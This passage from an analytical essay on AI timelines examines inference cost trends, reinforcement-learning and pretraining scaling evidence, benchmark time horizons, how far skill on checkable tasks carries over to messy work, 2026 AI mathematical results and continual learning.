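Developers reduce the cost by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, running models more efficiently, and using newer chips that do more arithmetic per dollar. They can also train models to use fewer tokens, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for that score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold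 a year.

Suppose AI can do a job but costs 100 times too much. It would become affordable in two years if costs fell tenfold a year, or in just under three if they fell fivefold a year. So even if the first AI able to do nearly all intellectual work were this expensive, the cost would delay its wide use by only two or three years. Forecasters who define AGI by what AI can do at any price should then expect it two or three years earlier than those who define it by the jobs AI actually takes over.

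This reasoning assumes that people want the same job done each year. If the hardest tasks AI can manage need ten times as much computation every year, while the cost per unit of computation falls only fivefold, the cost of those tasks doubles annually. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on benchmarks had depended on using more expensive models.

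Estimates of the fall in price vary widely. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* reports earlier Epoch AI figures of between 10 and 1,000 times a year, depending on model quality, but finds much smaller declines among open-licence models. Some of these figures measure the price per token, which is misleading if a new model uses 30 times as many tokens. Benchmarks also favour small models. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into the training data over time. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate large ones seem more brittle, and that below some size a model probably can't have strong general abilities. Office work is a harder test of a cheap model than familiar questions, so the figure of 5 to 10 times is probably too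 optimistic for the work that matters to AGI.

Prices could also rise for a while. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a compute shortage would make the best models more expensive, although everyday users could switch to smaller models that soon catch up.

Inference spending can rise because models are doing larger tasks, even when their progress doesn't depend on using more compute for tasks of the same size. To separate the two, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* compares the cost of AI with that of a person doing the same task. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour. One model does a one-hour task for $5, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $40. The cost per task has grown eightfold, but it is still 5% of what the programmer would charge. Spending can keep growing this way for as long as the models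 improve. If the successor instead needed $80 of compute for a one-hour task that the first model couldn't do, AI would have gone from 5% to 80% of the human cost, and another increase of that size would make it more expensive than the programmer.

Redwood Research suspects that most, but not all, progress in 2025 was sustainable. The models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably used much more inference relative to human cost. Redwood's graphs use invented data, so this is only a considered guess. A commenter suggested checking it by comparing how fast costs and task lengths grow. If task lengths double every four months and the cost per task doubles every three, then in a year task lengths grow 8-fold and costs 16-fold, so AI's cost relative to a person's doubles.

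### What controlled experiments show about RL

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training, but Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL for smaller models. They found that the success rate *R* depends on the computation *C* as follows:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the success rate would approach with unlimited RL. *C*mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply it improves. The curve is S-shaped when *C* is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

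For their longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, *A* was 0.645, *B* was 1.70 and *C*mid was 10,909 GPU-hours. The model therefore made half of its possible gain in the first 10,909 hours, about 93% by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. A further tenfold increase in GPU-hours would add only the last 2%. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it predicted the second half well. A power law, the kind of formula researchers use for pretraining, wrongly implied that the model would eventually solve everything.

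The ceiling on what RL can achieve depends on the model and how much it is allowed to write, so this gain may be less of a one-off than it looks. Letting the small model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised its ceiling, *A*, from 0.610 to 0.645. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL computation. Both differences exceed the error margin of about 0.02. A company that improves its base model can therefore get more from RL again, even after RL on the old model has almost stopped helping.

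The experiment can't show whether new problems would also raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues mostly trained models repeatedly on about 53,000 mathematics problems from one dataset and tested them on 1,000 others from the same dataset. In a smaller experiment that mixed mathematics and code, performance in each subject followed its own predictable curve. AI companies keep buying new tasks in new fields, and nobody has published a comparable curve for training that keeps adding such tasks.

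*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined how to divide an RL budget, defined as the product of problems per batch, attempts per problem, and training steps. Using about 120,000 GPU-hours and three base models, it found that larger budgets justify more attempts per problem, up to a point.

The earlier example of a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 tries shows why. Groups of eight attempts almost never contain a success. With 512 attempts, 40% of groups do (1 − 0.999⁵¹²), though each group takes 64 times as much computation. In their experiments, raising the number of attempts from 512 to as many as 2,048 brought no further benefit. They think this limit is to be expected when the base model and problem set stay the same, which agrees with the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found.

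The most direct evidence on how pretraining affects RL comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of up to a billion parameters on records of human games. They then trained the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used RL on puzzles with known solutions.

Models with lower prediction error after pretraining also did better after a large amount of RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games improved more with each tenfold increase in RL. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL grew too, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Pretraining had a similar effect in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

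Shen and colleagues also provide evidence on whether RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. On easy chess puzzles, RL mostly made the model more likely to choose moves it already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also made wrong moves more likely. When the larger models had 16 tries at each puzzle, RL helped very little, and additional pretraining often helped more. Sixteen tries are too few to show that a model could never solve a puzzle, and chess is much simpler than most intellectual work. Still, the results suggest that RL more often improves a model's reliability than gives it new abilities.

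These experiments support Ord's point that the gains from more RL on the same model and the same problems run out. But they weaken his conclusion, because RL builds on pretraining rather than having to replace it as a source of progress. If companies can make better base models, RL will start from a higher level and bring larger gains.

### Pretraining speeds up again

Ord treated the practical benefits of pretraining as stalled, though he allowed that the slump might be temporary. He didn't claim that larger models had stopped getting better at prediction. In late 2025, Transformer reported a similar diagnosis with a more hopeful forecast. Epoch AI's researchers thought that spending on post-training (all training after pretraining, including RL) couldn't keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year, after which very large pretraining runs might again become attractive.

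*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026), gives figures that allow a partial check. It reports the *log-perplexity* (the logarithm of perplexity) of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% and 40%. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model at about 0.76, or 47%, was the one that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

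Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. From 2022 until early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

How little the figures changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025 came mainly from what it did after pretraining, as Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This supports Ord's account of that period, but it also means that the stall that led many forecasters to push back their dates for AGI has ended, at least at OpenAI. Greg Brockman said in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 was the result of two years of research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* suggested that it could be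 the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o had been for o1 and o3.

Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the acceleration is an artifact of the measurement. This is possible because OpenAI tested its models on code from a single company, and a model could score better because its training data contained more similar code, without improving at anything else. The steep line also covers less than a year. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that such scores are hard to compare between companies, which train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. The result would be much more convincing if models from Google or Anthropic showed a similar acceleration on text unrelated to programming.

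OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation. Ord's argument was about the gains from adding more chips, and he said explicitly that better research methods were a different matter. If better methods explain most of the acceleration, Ord could be right about chips, and forecasters could still have been wrong to push back their AGI dates because of a stall.

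### What the overall trends show

METR's time horizons suggest that reasoning models brought more than a one-off gain. With only a one-off gain, AI's progress would have jumped once and then returned to its old pace. To measure a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that this length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At the first rate, the time horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year, and at the second, about 17-fold.

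If progress had returned to the old rate after Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour in February 2025, the best models a year later would have managed tasks of about three and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The 89-day doubling time is probably too short, because a correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, or about sevenfold growth a year, which is still well above the old rate.

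The series becomes much less informative after that, because Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Few such tasks were left, so a few more or fewer successes on the longest tasks would have changed the estimate a lot. Time horizons can therefore show that the faster pace lasted for more than a year after reasoning models arrived, but not whether it lasted through the summer of 2026.

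The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a later period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 8 points a year, the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 159, but Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra 167. So the index, too, kept rising at the faster rate for about a year after Ord expected the easy gains from RL to end. Reasoning models may not account for all of the speedup, since it began several months before o1 came out.

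A one-off gain can take several years, however, so a trend that holds until late 2026 doesn't rule one out. Companies may still have been increasing RL and inference during that time. OpenAI's pretraining figures show that its base models improved slowly between 2023 and 2025 while the index sped up, so the extra progress must have come from elsewhere, most likely RL and inference. In 2026 its pretraining improved seven times as fast, yet the index kept rising at about 16 points a year. If RL had still been contributing as much as before, the index would probably have accelerated. Pretraining seems instead to have taken over as the main source of progress just as the gains from RL were shrinking.

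This explanation isn't certain, because the index might respond slowly to better base models, some of the new models may not have been public by September, and Ord may be right about the measurement. But the available figures fit one method taking over from another better than they fit a single jump or a permanently faster trend in which each method keeps working equally well.

This gives forecasters reason to expect progress over the next few years and to be more cautious about later ones. Suppose each method lasts about two years, and there is an 80% chance that another is ready when it runs out. Extending the current trend from late 2026 to the end of 2032 then assumes about three changes of method, and the chance that all three happen on time is only about 51% (0.8³). A forecaster who simply extended the trend should therefore move some of her probability for AGI from the early 2030s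 to later dates, even though the trend has held so far.

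## Whether skill at checkable problems carries over to other work

Most of the scores that have risen quickly since 2024 come from tasks whose answers a program or an answer key can check. Jobs also involve work that can't be checked this way, such as deciding which of three projects to drop or calming an angry supplier. A forecaster who uses the scores to predict AGI has to judge how much *carry-over* to expect, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those a model trained on.

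### What people hoped for in early 2025

An earlier success gave people good reason to expect a lot of carry-over. When companies trained models to follow instructions, the models became helpful with nearly everything users asked for. 80,000 Hours says this led people to expect the same from RL on mathematics and code. The idea was also plausible because a model that has learned to look for a gap in a proof might notice a missing connection in a travel plan.

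During 2025 reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but they still couldn't dependably book a flight or organise an event. This disappointment made the AI company employee who spoke to 80,000 Hours expect AGI later. If skill at some kinds of work carries over to others, AGI could arrive much sooner. Suppose AGI needs competence in 100 kinds of work, and a company can train a model on 20 of them a year. This would take five years without carry-over, but only one if training on each kind also brought four others up to standard.

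Booking a flight is a poor test of carry-over, though, because it needs other skills that may have been weaker. Suppose a model must plan the trip correctly and then operate the airline's website. RL raises its planning success from 50% to 90%, but it still manages the website only 20% of the time, so its overall success rises from 10% to 18%. An observer would see a model that fails 82% of the time, even though the planning skill had carried over very well.

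Success at a task can also mislead, because outsiders who don't know what a company trained on can't tell whether the skill carried over from other work or was trained directly. Agents improved sharply at the end of 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, and 80,000 Hours attributes this to Anthropic training its models directly on agentic tasks. In July 2026 Wiblin still counted the amount of carry-over as one of the four biggest disagreements about AGI timelines. He suspected that the companies knew more from their own experiments but weren't publishing it.

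*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them. Imitation, rather than reinforcement learning, may therefore explain some of the poor carry-over in early models. But the other subjects were also tested with benchmarks, such as science questions and planning problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about practical work such as organising an event.

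### More ability or more reliability

There may also be less to carry over than the scores suggest, if RL only makes models more reliable at things they could already do. Researchers test this with a measure called *pass@k*, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* tries. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and RL changes a model's success rates as follows:

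| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one try | 1% | 60% |
| Problem B, one try | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average, one try | 0.75% | 30% |
| Average, within 256 tries | 82% | 50% |

The trained model is 40 times better than the base model on the usual score, which allows one try, but the base model solves more problems when both get 256 tries. This can happen because fewer than 4% of the training groups of eight attempts at problem B contain a success, so training almost never reinforces the approach that solves B. Training on problem A also makes the approaches that solve A more common, and these can crowd out the rare one that solved B.

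In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had only a few tries, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, did widen the range of problems it could solve.

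A model given many tries is also more likely to reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' successful attempts at hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of the problems. They also found similar results on code, where a guess almost never passes the tests. So luck probably explains only part of the result.

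A month later, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Its success rate on a single try rose by about 15 points in mathematics and about 55 on logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many tries it had, while the trained model succeeded nearly every time. RL can't have just made an existing ability more reliable on those puzzles, unless the starting model knew how to solve them and failed only because the answer format was unfamiliar.

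The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues found the largest gains on tasks that the starting model did worst, and on some mathematics tests their trained model solved no more problems than the starting model, or fewer, when both had many tries. Base models have already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, which leaves less for RL to add. The chess results of Shen and colleagues, in which RL mostly improved reliability, also fit this. All these models are far smaller than the ones companies sell. Several AI researchers told 80,000 Hours that RL had clearly made large models able to solve harder problems. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however much reasoning time they had, while newer ones can often do tasks that take a person several hours. But the newer models also have better base models and more training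 data, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

For most jobs, whether RL teaches a model something new or only makes it more reliable matters less than it seems. Generating 256 answers is useful only if somebody can pick out the right one. A program can do that for code, but reading 256 strategies for a company is impractical, and trying them one after another would ruin the company. In work that no program can check, a model that succeeds 60% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 1% of the time. But Wiblin reports a rule of thumb at METR that a model that succeeds at half of the tasks of a given length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More tries would help with the tasks it sometimes completes, but the ones it never completes require new ability.

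### A dispute over puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) seemed to show a hard limit on what reasoning models can do. It tested them on puzzles that can be made steadily harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed as the number grew. Near that point their reasoning also got shorter, and telling them the method didn't help.

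*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, replied that the test had confused reasoning with writing out long lists. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes the list only 36% of the time. The largest puzzles didn't fit within the models' output limits, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models could write a short program that prints the moves when asked for one.

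Later that year, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) described a system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Each call to a small model handled one move, and the system chose that move by repeated votes. This showed that AI systems can solve long puzzles. But people had supplied the method and divided up the work, and the question of carry-over is whether models can do both themselves in an unfamiliar job.

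### What the mathematics of 2026 can and can't show

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 impressed people so much partly because nobody had to divide up the work in such detail. Most of the announcements came from companies describing their own models, so it matters who has checked the claims.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has had the most thorough check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. A day later, two bodies independent of Anthropic, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, issued a certification, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their communities ran several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages,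 on a copy of the proof that couldn't run hidden code. They also confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

Alpöge also claims a more general version, but International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a certificate only for the classical one. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human fully understands the proof yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize.

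Confidence in the other results varies:

- **Unit distance problem (May).** Mathematicians studied the disproof by OpenAI's model and worked out why people had missed it.
- **Jacobian conjecture (July).** Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, which experts consider a milestone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture is about systems of polynomials, so anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample by calculation.
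- **Zeros of the zeta function (August).** Claude raised a proven lower bound on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says that two of its own mathematicians examined the work and that a Lean version passed the standard validation tool. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* adds that the company sent the paper to two outside experts.
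- **The six-dimensional sphere (August).** Alpöge announced that it has a complex structure, a question many geometers had failed to settle. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford described the accompanying paper, nearly 100 pages produced with Claude, as "poorly written", according to Quanta Magazine. Bad writing makes a proof harder for specialists to check.
- **Navier–Stokes equations (September).** OpenAI says that Lean certified its proof that these equations for moving fluids can break down, Scientific American reports. In November, mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but hadn't fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.
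- **OpenAI's batch of results (October).** Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results released at once. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

The certified results alone show that AI can do research mathematics at the highest level. They were also a surprise. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at only 10%, according to Understanding AI.

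Results in mathematics are weak evidence that skill carries over to other work, because mathematics is where companies can most easily train models and check their answers. In May 2026 Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the techniques behind the newest models probably work best in coding and mathematics, where formal verification applies. Someone with his view would have expected AI to succeed at mathematics before management, though not so quickly. *Understanding AI* accepts that the proof may foreshadow faster AI research, but also considers a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggles to plan a wedding.

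The proofs would be stronger evidence of carry-over if they contained a kind of thinking that training hadn't directly rewarded. Wiblin suggests one candidate, a flash of insight that recasts a whole problem. He had never seen a model produce one, and he thinks it might also help in economics or AI research. The unit distance result came from methodical elimination. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the full hypothesis, used many ideas that people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different. If mathematicians find a new concept in it, Marcus's position will be harder to defend. They will also have to work out who contributed what, since Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach before Claude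 went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

### Training on work that someone has to judge

If a company can't rely on skill at checkable problems carrying over to other work, it can try using RL on tasks that have no definite answer. One method is to replace the answer key with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and have another model grade replies against it. Suppose a patient describes chest pain. The rubric might give 5 points for telling him to get emergency help, 3 for not recommending a drug without asking about allergies, and 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted. A reply that meets only the first two criteria scores 8 out of 10. Training can then favour it over a reply that scores 5, just as it favours a correct sum over a wrong one.

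*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested training with rubrics on a small model in medicine and science. On a test of medical conversations, this method beat training with a single overall grade by up to about 30%. The graders also used rubrics to score that test, so the result shows that a model can learn to satisfy detailed criteria, but not that patients would do better.

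Results on ordinary office tasks suggest that training of some kind has improved models' work well beyond mathematics. OpenAI's GDPval test contains well-specified computer tasks written by experienced people in 44 professions. In September 2025, human graders preferred the best models' work to a professional's about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But those later graders were AI models. Human graders might have been less generous, and they might have disagreed with one another, as people do about writing. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI remains remarkably bad at writing, but he quotes the researcher Dan Hendrycks calling one of Google's newest models great at it. A rubric can't settle such a disagreement, because the critics would write different rubrics.

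Most jobs aren't lists of well-specified tasks, either. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that people often have to work out what needs doing, while the goal changes and other people get involved. Wiblin goes through several attempts to test AI on work closer to this:

- In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Models went from finishing with about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the designers think a good human player would make over $60,000.
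- In the AI Village, models carry out real projects. They raised $2,000 for charity and held an event in a park that 23 people attended. Wiblin thought this a thin record, partly because they spent too long planning.
- Andon Labs put models in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and dealt with the Swedish authorities, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.
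- AA-Briefcase asks for a month of work in fields such as product management. The best model, Fable, completed everything in a task about 3% of the time.

The last figure may exaggerate how weak the models are, because errors compound over a month's work as they do over a long proof. If the work had 20 parts, a model that completed all of them 3% of the time could be getting each part right 84% of the time. The café's failure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most new cafés run by people fail too. The experiments do show that models were still poor at running things in mid-2026, though better than a year earlier. They can't show whether the gap between models' performance on clean and messy work is shrinking, because nobody has a common scale for both.

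Even if companies can train models on judged tasks one after another, it isn't clear that this will produce general ability. In a reply to Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis compared the approach to Cyc, a project that had experts enter common-sense rules by hand. Its founders expected that with enough rules, it would eventually be able to learn the rest on its own. After about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, it had 30 million entries and still couldn't. But Ruthenis conceded that if language models' time horizons kept growing past a month, they might automate much of AI research without ever becoming what he would call AGI. And unlike Cyc's rules, instruction-following did generalize from a limited set of examples to almost everything users asked.

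### How long a task AI can do inside an AI company

AI companies have begun to measure their agents on real assignments from their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents without human help rose from 23% to 46% on assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours.

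In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these data, and similar figures from Google, to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. He estimates that, at 80% reliability, AI can do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's benchmark trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index would imply roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times his estimate, and six hours at Google, 41 times his estimate. His OpenAI figure is generous, because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools.

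If the gap stayed the same size, it would delay AI rather than stop it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. Part of the gap was also predictable, because METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of 3.3, or about seven months.

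Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But the growth rate depends heavily on the reliability required. If you fit the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That means it doubles every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough, since it uses two points a month and the 80% values lie far outside them, but it explains how optimists and sceptics can use the same data. Agents got much better at long assignments but hardly more dependable on short ones. The improvement on long assignments matters more for forecasting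 how much AI helps researchers who check its work, while the lack of progress on dependability matters more for forecasting when a company could do without its programmers.

Todd gives a reason to expect a delay rather than a permanently slower pace. When METR rated its tasks for messiness, AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. But none of those tasks was as messy as original research, so the finding may not apply to the work Naam has in mind.

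The results by type of work don't fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models, although companies have trained them most on code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The coding assignments may have been longer or harder, but the figures give reason to doubt that AI is good at everything involving code and bad at everything involving people.

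According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI also cautions that part of the rise since March may reflect a change in which tasks its researchers delegate. If monitoring made up 20% of the assignments in March and writing code for finished models made up the rest, agents would complete 36% of them at the success rates above. If monitoring grew to 40%, they would complete 47% without having improved. Researchers may instead hand over harder work as the agents get better, in which case Naam's flat 80% horizon would understate the progress. OpenAI could check for both effects by giving each new model the same sample of old assignments.

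## Whether AI can help remove the remaining bottlenecks

Poor carry-over to ordinary jobs needn't delay AGI by much if AI can speed up the research that supplies the missing abilities.

### Why continual learning comes up so often

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience on the job, without a separate training run. Suppose a model handles a company's invoices. On Monday a manager explains that one supplier always quotes prices without tax, and the model applies the correction for the rest of the session because the explanation is in its context (the text it can read at one time). On Tuesday a new session starts with the same parameters, and the model repeats the mistake unless somebody saved the correction in a file that it reads. A file works well for a rule like this one, but less well for what a bookkeeper learns over a year about which odd invoices are worth a phone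 call, because she couldn't write all of that down.

People cite this gap more than others partly because it would explain many failures at once. Nearly every job has local habits that no training environment covers, and a system that could learn on the job might also acquire other missing skills for itself. Patel's example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is robotics. People can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little practice, so he thinks the hardware is already good enough and the missing part is a learner. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes.

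One reader of the essay suggested that the problem is hard because a model makes different mistakes at different times, which makes it difficult to design training that catches and corrects them all. A calculus teacher, by comparison, can prepare for students' mistakes because most students make the same few.

Patel expected continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has. GPT-3 showed that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its context, and companies have been improving that ability ever since. He thought some company would probably release a first version of continual learning in 2026 and its rivals would soon copy it, but that reaching human level would take another 5 to 10 years. He also expected diminishing returns from experience, since the first thousand copies of a model working as consultants would learn a lot, but the millionth might see almost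 nothing new.

The best-known achievements of 2026 provide little evidence about whether the first part of this prediction came true. A model can prove a theorem or write a large program in one long session, with its notes available throughout, and retain nothing afterwards. Better evidence would be a model that does a job better in its sixth month than in its first, with no training run in between, and that also outperforms a fresh copy given the same notes. The results that led forecasters to revise their predictions in 2026 were of other kinds, so a forecaster who listed continual learning as a bottleneck has little reason to remove it.

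### Patel and Kokotajlo on who would solve it

Patel considered the idea that companies might first build a superhuman AI researcher and then let millions of copies of it work out how to learn from experience. He compared this to a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm behind general intelligence, which people have been looking for for most of a century.

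Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied under the essay that the systems only have to speed up ordinary AI research. A model that forgets what it has learned can still write the code for an experiment that a person designed. He imagined a future Claude that could do almost all the programming, analyse results fairly well, and suggest ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed). If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, 5 to 15 years of work will remain a few years from now. He thought such a model could cut that to 1 to 3 years, which would require research to go five times as fast.

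In *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, companies at first just update their models more often, every month and then every week. Partway through 2027, AI-accelerated research produces a more human-like method. In his comment he still expected roughly this sequence, but over a longer period. He also suggested two ways companies might manage without a new method. They might rely on the learning by a population of copies discussed earlier. Or training in enough different environments might produce agents that can work out an unfamiliar situation as they go, keeping notes for themselves, so that learning within the context would take the place of continual learning.

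The two men disagree more about how research gets done than about what the models lack. Faster programming won't help much if the missing method needs one deep idea, and having that idea takes the kind of learning that models can't do. But if researchers will find the method by trying many plausible designs, an assistant that learns nothing from week to week could still save them years. Patel later came to think that researchers could have found the transformer this way.

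### How much time a faster pace saves

Suppose continual learning needs ten more years of research at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and it stays there, the work takes five years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, it takes about 2.2. In the first year, researchers get through 2.9 years' worth of work and in the second year 5.8, which leaves 1.3 years' worth that they finish within two months. In general, the amount of work they complete in *T* years is

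2 × (2^*T* − 1) / ln 2,

which reaches 10 when *T* is about 2.16.

| Pace of research | 10 years of work takes | 20 years of work takes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, twice the old pace | 5 years | 10 years |
| Constant, five times the old pace | 2 years | 4 years |
| Twice the old pace, doubling every year | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |

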